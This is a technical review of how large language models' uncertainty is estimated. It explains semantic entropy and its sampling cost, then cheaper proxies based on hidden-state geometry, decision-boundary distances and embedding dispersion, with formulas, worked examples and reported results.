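# Embedding-based shortcuts for estimating the uncertainty of large language models: how they work and what accuracy they cost

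## What sampling measures and why it is expensive

A large language model produces text in small pieces, picking each at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The result can be fluent whether or not it is true, so people who build on such models want a number next to each answer that indicates how likely the answer is to be wrong. Uncertainty estimation is the field that supplies those numbers. A well-tested approach asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A score computed from several sampled answers is a sampled measure. It works on many sorts of question, but it multiplies the computation each question requires.

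Because sampling takes so much computation, researchers have looked for proxies, which are scores that take less computation and are used in place of the sampled measure. Many proxies are geometric. Language models represent text as vectors, and a proxy can measure how widely a set of vectors spreads (dispersion) or how far a vector moves during a computation or after a small disturbance (drift). A proxy can also be a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained on the vectors. To judge a proxy, a reader needs to know what the sampled measure captures, why it takes so much computation, and what it would mean for a proxy to replace it.

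### Tokens, vectors and the output distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, often three or four characters long, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given a prompt x and the tokens already written, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one:

$$p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

A sampling procedure then draws one token and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) describes this process as a tree. Each branch adds one token and carries that token's probability, and each complete path is one possible answer. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole answer. The output distribution consists of these probabilities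 for all the answers the model could produce to a prompt. The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the answer, so nobody can write the distribution out in full, but it can be sampled. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the most probable tokens, with lower temperatures favouring them more.

The model processes each token through a stack of layers before producing the next set of probabilities. At every token position, each layer computes a vector called a hidden state, typically a list of thousands of numbers, written $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for token t at layer ℓ. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the top-layer hidden state at the latest position, and the hidden states in lower layers are intermediate results. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can read the hidden states, but customers of commercial services usually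 cannot.

An embedding is also a vector, but it represents the meaning of a whole text, and texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that lie close together. It can come from a separate encoder or from the language model itself. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) passed each sampled answer through a dedicated embedding model and kept 128 numbers per answer. In one variant of the method proposed in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the embedding of an answer is the language model's middle-layer hidden state at the answer's last token.

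### Why token probabilities mislead

The standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Its unit is the nat when it is computed with natural logarithms. The entropy of the output distribution is one natural candidate for measuring a model's uncertainty.

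The problem is that the same meaning can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats, and the answers conflict. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" at the same probability, the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now answers Paris with probability 0.9. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris wordings before computing the entropy gives 0.33. Token probabilities thus mix uncertainty about content with uncertainty about phrasing, and for most purposes only the content matters.

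Answer length also distorts the estimate, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. Longer answers therefore look less probable and contribute more to the entropy. A common remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, though they concede that it has little theoretical justification.

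### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over the meanings of a model's possible answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues refined it and tested it more widely in *Nature* in 2024. Researchers usually evaluate proxies against it.

Sampling means drawing M answers to the same prompt, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1. They also generated one answer at temperature 0.1, which is the one they graded as right or wrong.

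Answers are grouped by meaning, and two belong together if each entails the other, or follows logically from it. The test has to run in both directions because a detailed answer usually entails a vaguer one, but not the reverse. It also has to include the question, because "Paris" is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about the capital of France. A natural language inference (NLI) model makes the judgement by labelling the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, which is small for a language model, and compared its verdicts on equivalence with hand labels for 300 generations. It was right for 92.7% of them on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and for 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. A wrong grouping directly affects the score.

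The grouping is greedy. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with a single member of every existing group. If the two match in both directions, the answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new group.

**Take the entropy.** The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers s that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those sums:

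$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

The sum covers only the groups found in the sample, because nobody can list every possible meaning. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to add up to one, since they may not do so after length normalisation.

The discrete form is simpler and needs no token probabilities. It counts answers. If $n_k$ of the M answers fall into group k, then

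$$SE_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{M} \log \frac{n_k}{M}$$

Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well as the full one. It also works with services that return only text, so they used it for GPT-4.

Suppose ten answers to a question about Scotland's capital fall into three groups: six amount to Edinburgh, three to Glasgow and one to Aberdeen. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

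$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy would have been 0 if all ten answers had agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had differed. Ten answers allow only 42 combinations of group sizes, so the discrete form of the score is coarse and can take at most 42 values. One answer can also change it a lot. If the single Aberdeen answer had been Edinburgh, the entropy would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.61, so an estimate from ten samples can be rough.

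The score describes how much the model's answers to a prompt vary, so it is the same whichever answer the user sees.

### Counting the cost

Most of the computation goes into generating the samples. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) write in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that methods usually draw 5 to 10 samples, which increases computation 5-to-10-fold. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives the same range for multi-sample methods. Some studies draw more samples, such as Phillips and colleagues, who drew 32 answers per prompt. The computation grows with the number of samples times their length, and the model must generate the tokens within each sample one after another because each depends on those before it.

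The number of entailment checks grows faster than the number of answers. In the worst case, every pair of answers must be checked in both directions, and M answers form M(M−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten answers and 496 for 32. But the greedy algorithm compares a new answer with only one member of each group, so the Scottish example needs between 12 and 22 comparisons, depending on the order of the answers. Each check also takes little compute if the answers are short. Kuhn and colleagues note that comparing a pair with their small NLI model takes less time than generating one token with the main model. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise reports that generation takes most of the compute in practice, although clustering is formally quadratic.

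That conclusion depends on the judge and on the length of the text. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as their entailment judge because it agreed well with human raters, but a call to a model of that size takes far more computation than a pass through DeBERTa. With long answers, a method may split each response into segments or facts and compare those across responses. *AGSC* (2026) reports timings in which entailment checks become a new bottleneck for a long-text method that compares sentences pair by pair. *Embedding Trust* (2025) notes that an NLI model has to read each pair of texts together, while the similarities between embeddings can all be computed at once, even though there are just as many pairs. This difference accounts for much of the appeal of dispersion measures, although they remove only the entailment step and still require sampling.

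### Compute and waiting time

Drawing ten samples means generating ten times as many tokens, but it need not take ten times as long, because the samples are independent and can be generated in parallel. A GPU generating a single short answer spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for ten answers at once. Kim and colleagues timed each stage for a four-billion-parameter model on part of an H100 GPU and found these median times per question:

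| Stage | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, always taking the most probable token | 4.14 s | 0.75 s |
| Ten sampled answers in one batch | 4.41 s | 1.28 s |
| Entailment clustering | 0.18 s | 0.13 s |

On CoQA the batch of ten took 7% longer than a single answer, and on SQuAD, another passage-based question set, it took 71% longer. Kim and colleagues warn that the absolute times are specific to their hardware, but they still show how much a claimed speed-up depends on the baseline. A proxy that avoids ten extra generations saves the same computation either way, but it saves the user little waiting if the samples would have run alongside the answer. If the system draws the samples only after completing the answer, the user waits roughly twice as long on CoQA.

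Serving software reduces the computation further by reusing work on the prompt. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results in the key-value cache and uses them to generate every later token. Widely used serving systems such as vLLM and SGLang can reuse the cached results for a shared prompt across requests, as *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes, so the model doesn't have to process the same question ten times to produce ten samples. The saving is largest when the prompt is long and the answers are short.

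*FastDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the sharing to the answers themselves. The system checks each answer against ten additional samples and then corrects the doubtful ones. As long as several samples have produced the same tokens, it computes the next-token probabilities once and draws from them separately for each sample. If four samples all begin "The capital is", they share the computation until one continues with "Lyon" and the others with "Paris". This does not change the statistics, because each sample's tokens are still drawn independently. The method merged 29.3% of the token computations in the workload with one-sentence answers, but only 6.7% with paragraphs of about 120 words, because longer texts soon diverge.

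The same experiments measured processor time separately from the number of questions completed per second. The system stops sampling once the unfinished samples can no longer change the verdict. For short answers, this raised the number of questions completed per second by 8.1% but didn't consistently save processor time. For long answers, it also cut processor time by 5.7%. Li and colleagues ran 32 questions at once on a single processor, which is closer to a working service than timing one question at a time. Parallel samples add little delay when a machine has spare capacity, but on a busy machine every additional sample delays the answers to other questions.

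### Long reasoning and agents

Sampling takes more computation when the model writes more, and models now write much more before answering. A reasoning model produces a long worked solution, called a trace, before its final answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, so ten samples of one question could run to 600,000 tokens. Uncertainty scores based on agreement often use only the final answers, even though the traces took nearly all the computation. Prompt sharing saves little here because the prompt is a small part of the total, and traces this long probably share even fewer opening tokens than the paragraphs in Li and colleagues' test.

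Using fewer samples makes the uncertainty estimate less accurate. In mathematics, Del and colleagues measured how well agreement among the sampled answers separated right from wrong, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score was 70.6 with two samples, 76.1 with five and 79.4 with eight. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, estimate that sampling-based methods need 10 to 20 times as much computation as a single pass, and consider this prohibitive when one pass already takes thousands of tokens. For comparison, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, kept one finished trace in the cache and had the model restate only its final answer, which added 2% to the running time.

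Sampling takes even more computation for agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, calling tools such as search engines or databases. Drawing ten alternatives at every step of a 50-step task requires 500 additional model calls. An early error can cause errors in every later step, so a warning has to arrive during the run to be useful. Phillips and colleagues therefore argue that an uncertainty estimate for agents must be fast compared with the model it monitors.

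Sampling an agent's actions also raises a problem that faster hardware would not solve. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the wording of an action does not determine its effect. Different database queries can return the same result, and identical calls can return different results if the environment changes between them. A standard NLI model cannot judge such cases, so semantic entropy over actions would need a separate definition of equivalence for each task. If entire runs are sampled, they may differ because of the environment as well as the model, which makes the model's uncertainty harder to isolate.

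### Two yardsticks for a proxy

Researchers evaluate proxies in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

Fidelity is how well a proxy reproduces the sampled measure. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. Sort n questions by the sampled measure and again by the proxy, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of question i. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

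The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Because it depends only on order, it can be used to compare a distance between vectors with an entropy in nats. Kim and colleagues use it to show when two scores are practically the same. One quantity they computed from forty perturbed passes through a model had a rank correlation of 0.967 to 0.995 with the plain entropy from a single pass, and they concluded that it added no information by itself. Semantic entropy produces ties, because every question on which all the samples agree has a score of exactly zero. A proxy that varies continuously will still put those questions in some order, so its rank correlation falls short of 1 even if it agrees with the sampled measure everywhere else.

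Detection accuracy is how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. The usual statistic is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two wrong answers have semantic entropies of 0.90 and 0, and three right answers have 0, 0 and 0.33. The wrong answer at 0.90 is higher than all three right answers, which counts as 3. The wrong answer at 0 ties with two and is lower than the third, which counts as 1. The AUROC is the total divided by the six wrong-right pairs, 4/6 or 0.67. Like rank correlation, AUROC does not depend on the scale of the score, so it does not show whether the score is calibrated, meaning whether answers given 80% confidence are right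 80% of the time.

By this measure, semantic entropy is good but far from perfect. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for the entropy of token sequences without grouping by meaning. They designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random seed might well have changed them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Sampling exposes this kind of error, but not one that the model learned in training and repeats every time. Ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero, like the wrong answer that scored 0 in the example above.

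A proxy that reproduced the sampled measure perfectly would have the same blind spot and the same AUROC on the same answers. It would be a useful detector on some sets of questions and a weak one on others. Phillips and colleagues found that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.804 on TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall, but only 0.663 on a selection of open-ended questions from MMLU, which requires more reasoning.

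A method can detect errors accurately without closely approximating semantic entropy. In the same experiments, a single-pass probe trained only on whether answers were correct scored 0.679 on the MMLU questions, slightly above semantic entropy. The gap is smaller than the variation between models, so the two are better treated as tied. On TriviaQA, the probe scored 0.771, below semantic entropy. Pandey and colleagues used a score that departs further from semantic entropy. It compares how often a reasoning trace contains hedging words with how often it contains checking words, and adds the model's stated confidence. It reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy from ten samples.

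A proxy with high fidelity to semantic entropy can also be poor at detecting errors. Suppose a model gets five of a hundred questions wrong, and those five have the highest semantic entropy, so semantic entropy has an AUROC of 1. A proxy that keeps the other 95 questions in the same order but ranks the five wrong ones lowest has an AUROC of 0. Its rank correlation with semantic entropy is still about 0.71, which many readers would accept as a fair match. Because rank correlation gives every question equal weight and AUROC depends entirely on where the errors rank, a correlation with semantic entropy cannot replace a test against correct answers.

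## How a move in hidden-state space changes the output distribution

A geometric proxy measures distances between vectors, while the sampled measure depends on probabilities. The two are related because a language model computes its probabilities from its hidden states. This relation is simplest at the top layer, where one matrix and a softmax turn the hidden state into next-token probabilities. From these two steps, we can calculate how a small move changes the probabilities and see why two moves of equal length can have very different effects.

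### From a displacement to a change in probabilities

Let h be the top-layer hidden state at the latest token. The model has an output vector $w_v$ for every token v in its vocabulary, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix W. The product $w_v \cdot h$ is the token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, so that they add up to one:

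$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{w_v \cdot h}}{\sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h}}$$

Adding a displacement d to h changes each logit by $\delta_v = w_v \cdot d$ and gives a new distribution p′. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p′ is from p. It is the average, under p, of $\log(p_v/p'_v)$, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Substituting the new probabilities gives

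$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \log \sum_v p_v e^{\delta_v} - \sum_v p_v \delta_v$$

This is exact. When the changes are small, the first term is approximately the mean of the δ values plus half their variance. The second term cancels the mean, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(Wd) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v p_v (\delta_v - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_v p_v \delta_v$$

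Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, rewrites the variance as a sum over pairs of tokens, each contributing $p_u p_v (\delta_u - \delta_v)^2$. A pair therefore matters only if both tokens have some probability and the displacement changes their logits by different amounts. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, both "cup" and "glass" may be likely. Raising both logits equally doesn't affect which of the two is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can reverse it.

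So far the formula describes sensitivity to a particular move. It becomes a measure of uncertainty when the move has no preferred direction. If the components of d are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², then the average divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_v p_v \,\| w_v - \bar w \|^2, \qquad \bar w = \sum_v p_v w_v$$

The sum is the dispersion of the output vectors, weighted by probability. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over tokens whose output vectors lie far apart. So the same random push tends to change an uncertain prediction more than a confident one, which is why noise-injection methods can use the size of the change to estimate uncertainty. Unlike entropy, the sum depends on which tokens share the probability. Two tokens with nearly identical output vectors add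 almost nothing to it, even if each has probability 0.5.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). A state (a, b) gives them the logits a + b and a − b. Since a adds the same amount to both logits, only b affects the probabilities. The table shows four steps of length 0.5, for any value of c.

| Start | Step | Probability of the first token | KL divergence |
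|---|---|---|---|
| (c, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.500 → 0.500 | 0 |
| (c, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.500 → 0.731 | 0.120 |
| (c, 3) | (0, 0.5) | 0.9975 → 0.9991 | 0.0009 |
| (c, 3) | (0, −0.5) | 0.9975 → 0.9933 | 0.0018 |

From (c, 0), one step leaves the output distribution unchanged and the other raises the first token's probability from 50% to 73%. The variance formula gives 0.125 for the second step, close to the exact value of 0.120. From the confident state (c, 3), the formula gives 0.0012 for a vertical step in either direction, about a hundredth as much. All four steps have a Euclidean length of 0.5.

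Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, can even rank the steps in the wrong order. A step of (0.5, 0) from (1, 3) has a cosine distance of 0.0101 but leaves the output unchanged. A step of (0, 0.5) from the same point changes the output, but its cosine distance is only 0.0009. By either measure, plain drift ignores the direction of the move and the model's current confidence.

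### How far plain distance misleads in real models

To test the effect of direction in ten models with up to eight billion parameters, Xu took the 5% of directions in the final hidden state that W amplifies least and replaced the state's component in them with its average value. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted distribution several times as much. Between 85% and 99% of the excess involved the two most probable tokens, whose output vectors differ unusually strongly along these directions. Depending on the model, the replacement changed the distribution more than the random changes did in only 47% to 68% of documents.

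Confidence can also make the output distribution less sensitive to a displacement. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, only differences among those few affect the distribution. If a model is choosing between "father" and "uncle", a displacement can raise "mother" relative to "father" and still barely change the distribution, because the probability of "mother" starts near zero.

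The size of a move is still informative. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) ran 303 tests that switched off individual features in one layer of a 410-million-parameter model and measured the resulting KL divergence. The variance formula, extended to that layer, had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured values, compared with 0.896 for the strength of the feature's activation alone. These results come from 57 features in a single model, but they suggest that a crude measure of size can rank many moves about right and still be badly wrong about particular ones.

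### Where the derivation stops

The calculation assumes that W acts directly on the hidden state, but models normalise the state first. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains a common method, which is to divide the state by its root mean square. The formula therefore holds for the normalised state. Before normalisation, the same displacement has less effect on a long vector than on a short one. If the two-token model first scaled every state to length 1, the step (0, 0.5) would give a KL divergence of 0.097 from (1, 0) but only 0.0012 from (10, 0). Cosine distance accounts for this effect, which is a reason to prefer it to Euclidean distance for unnormalised states, but it still does not depend on the output vectors.

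Normalisation also lets a model change its confidence through directions that W barely amplifies, an effect that a calculation from Wd alone would miss. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found last-layer neurons that write almost entirely into such directions. These neurons make the hidden state longer, so normalisation shrinks its other components and the logits move closer together. When the researchers held the normalisation scale fixed, much of the neurons' effect on the model's loss disappeared, and in some cases only a small fraction remained.

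At earlier layers, a displacement passes through the rest of the network before it reaches W. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the earlier one. A small displacement d changes the final hidden state by roughly Jd, and the divergence is about half the variance of WJd. Picozzi checked this prediction at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the depth of 11 models. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The steps were very small, and related predictions became less accurate for larger ones. The effect of a step also depends most on its direction at early and middle layers, so plain distance is least reliable there.

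Layer-drift scores compare states at two different layers. The formula applies to two possible states at the same layer, so it can't be used alone to interpret the distance from one layer to the next.

The last gap is between the next-token distribution and the distribution over whole answers. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the next-token divergences along each text, averaged over texts drawn from the first distribution. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses this identity to estimate the divergence from sampled texts, computing the next-token divergence exactly at each position. Doing the same for an uncertainty score would require the sampling that a proxy is meant to avoid.

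Next-token probabilities also reflect both wording and meaning, so a move that only shifts the opening from "Paris" to "It's Paris" can produce a large KL divergence without changing semantic entropy. Conversely, the model may assign high probability to the opening words "The capital is" but split its probability among several cities for the name that follows.

### Distance to a decision boundary

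One way to take account of the output vectors is to measure where the hidden state lies, without moving it. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of the next token as a classification with one class per token. W divides the space of hidden states into regions according to which token has the highest logit, and two tokens have equal logits on the boundary between their regions. In the two-token example, the boundary is the horizontal axis, so the state (c, 0) lies on it and (c, 3) lies 3 units away.

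Liu and colleagues adapted two scores from out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike those a classifier was trained on. Let m be the token with the highest logit. For a model without bias terms, such as the Llama model they tested, the scores are

$$\mathrm{NCI}(h) = \frac{w_m \cdot h}{\|h\|}, \qquad \mathrm{fDBD}(h) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{v \in K} \frac{|(w_m - w_v) \cdot h|}{\|w_m - w_v\| \, \|h\|}$$

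NCI, short for neural-collapse-inspired, is the top logit divided by the length of the state. fDBD, the fast decision-boundary-based detector, uses the k tokens with the next-highest logits. For each one, it computes the shortest distance the state would have to move for that token to tie with the top token m, divided by the length of the state. Low values of either score indicate uncertainty. Both methods average their scores over all the tokens in the answer, and neither needs extra generation or training.

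The models were tested on commonsense questions (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra (AQuA), and wrote out their reasoning. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. The baseline, perplexity, is computed from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
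| | Semantic entropy, 3 samples | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |
| | NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| | fDBD, k chosen per dataset | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| | Semantic entropy, 3 samples | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| | NCI | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| | fDBD, k chosen per dataset | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The comparison with semantic entropy is limited because three answers allow only three combinations of group sizes, and the sampling temperature of 0.5 further reduces disagreement. Liu and colleagues varied the number of samples only for SelfCheckGPT-NLI, a method that looks for contradictions between samples. Its AUROC on AQuA with the Llama model was 0.660 with three samples and 0.665 with ten. They argue that valid chains of reasoning vary so much that comparing them reveals little about correctness. That is plausible, but it doesn't show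 how semantic entropy would have done with ten samples.

Perplexity is a fairer baseline because it also needs only one answer. fDBD improved on it by 0.03 to 0.11 in every column. On an A100 GPU, fDBD increased generation time by about 2%, from 31.94 to 32.71 milliseconds per token. On a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, fDBD still did better than perplexity on all three datasets, but NCI did worse than perplexity on GSM8K, scoring 0.758 against 0.769.

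Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. Semantic entropy does comparatively well on such questions. The tests measure only detection accuracy, not whether the boundary scores closely match semantic entropy. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) later adapted the same two scores to guide changes to a model's hidden states.

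### Same outputs, different geometry

Boundary distances still depend on the coordinates used for the hidden states. If we multiply the second coordinate of every state in the two-token model by ten and divide the second coordinate of both output vectors by ten, the logits don't change. But the step (0, 0.5) becomes (0, 5), and the state that was 3 units from the boundary is now 30 units from it.

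If two models give identical next-token probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map relates their final hidden states, provided that the vectors in at least one of the models span the whole space. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' next-token probabilities does not guarantee a similar relation.

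Their construction creates a second model by assigning the same output vectors to the tokens in a different order and moving the hidden states to match. Each state stays close to its own token's vector, but its neighbours change. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident, and the neighbours then have almost no effect on the probabilities. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The linear similarity between their hidden states never exceeded 0.001, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

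Two image classifiers trained separately on the same data showed a related effect. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they are more an example of equal performance than of nearly equal distributions.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that closeness in logits does guarantee similar representations. KL divergence gives a guarantee only if every token has at least some minimum probability τ, and the bound on the squared logit distance is then

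$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00001. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then limit the squared logit distance only to about 53,000, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

So an uncertainty threshold or probe fitted to one model's hidden states may fail on another model with almost the same output distribution. The theorems show what is possible, but training may produce more regular results. Picozzi compared ten independently trained models by whether they put the same pairs of contexts close together. The mean rank correlation between models was 0.62 for distances between middle-layer states and 0.88 for distances between next-token distributions.

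## Measuring the spread of sampled answers with embeddings

Semantic entropy summarises the complete answers a model might give, whereas the distance from a hidden state to a decision boundary describes only the model's choice of the next token. Several methods therefore still sample answers, but they turn each one into an embedding and measure how widely the embeddings spread. The only computation this saves is the entailment checks.

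### Comparing answers and combining the comparisons

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, describe these methods as two steps. An operator s compares two answers to the question x and returns a similarity. An aggregator F then reduces the table of all similarities to one uncertainty score U:

$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x), \qquad U = F(S)$$

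In semantic entropy, the operator is an NLI model that returns 1 if two answers entail each other and 0 otherwise. The aggregator groups the answers and takes the entropy of the groups. Most dispersion measures use cosine similarity as the operator, which is the dot product when both embeddings have length 1. Some measures use embeddings from an external sentence encoder, and others use the model's own hidden states.

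The choice of operator determines how much time a method saves. An NLI model needs 380 passes to compare every pair among 20 answers in both directions. An encoder needs only 20, and the dot products take almost no time. Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question for the entailment checks and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for an encoder. These times exclude generating the answers.

The time saved looks much smaller when the time spent generating answers is included. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, drew ten answers per question from three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, semantic entropy took 11.7 seconds per question and their geometric score took 9.5, nearly all of it spent generating the answers. Even if comparing the answers had taken no time, the total would have fallen by only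 about 19%. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, likewise found that their score added only 0.06 seconds per question.

### Formulas for dispersion

Let $u_1, \ldots, u_N$ be the embeddings of N answers, each with length 1. The simplest aggregator takes the average similarity over all pairs and subtracts it from one. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, call the result semantic embedding uncertainty (SEU):

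$$\mathrm{SEU} = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

They also propose an amortised version that estimates the uncertainty in a single pass.

Another option is to measure how far the embeddings lie from their mean, $\bar u$. The average squared distance turns out to be SEU again, apart from a constant:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i \| u_i - \bar u \|^2 = 1 - \|\bar u\|^2 = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathrm{SEU}$$

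With a fixed number of answers, the two scores rank questions identically. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, instead add up the absolute differences in every coordinate, which is the ℓ1 distance. This gives the radial dispersion score:

$$\mathrm{RDS} = \sum_i \| u_i - \bar u \|_1$$

A weighted version multiplies each answer's distance by its share of the total probability and computes the mean with the same weights. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the squared distance levels off when answers point in opposite directions, because the mean then approaches zero and the score cannot exceed 1. The ℓ1 distance has the drawback of depending on the coordinate axes, so rotating all the embeddings together would change the score without changing any similarity between answers.

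Other aggregators use the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the similarity matrix S, which add up to N. If all the answers have the same embedding, one eigenvalue equals N and the rest are zero. If the embeddings point in several directions, the total is divided among several eigenvalues. Hoche and colleagues compute the entropy of these shares, known as the spectral entropy:

$$H_{\mathrm{spec}} = -\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{N} \log \frac{\lambda_i}{N}$$

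Effective rank, the score that Wang and colleagues use, is very similar. It starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix whose columns are the embeddings, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of their matrix of dot products:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The result lies between 1 and N, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as the effective number of distinct meanings. They take the embeddings from the model's middle layer, at the last token of each answer.

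EigenScore, from Chen and colleagues, uses the same kind of hidden state but averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Z is the matrix whose columns are the K answers' hidden states, J subtracts from each column the average of its own coordinates, and α is a small constant:

$$\mathrm{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K} \log\det(Z^\top J Z + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_i \log \lambda_i$$

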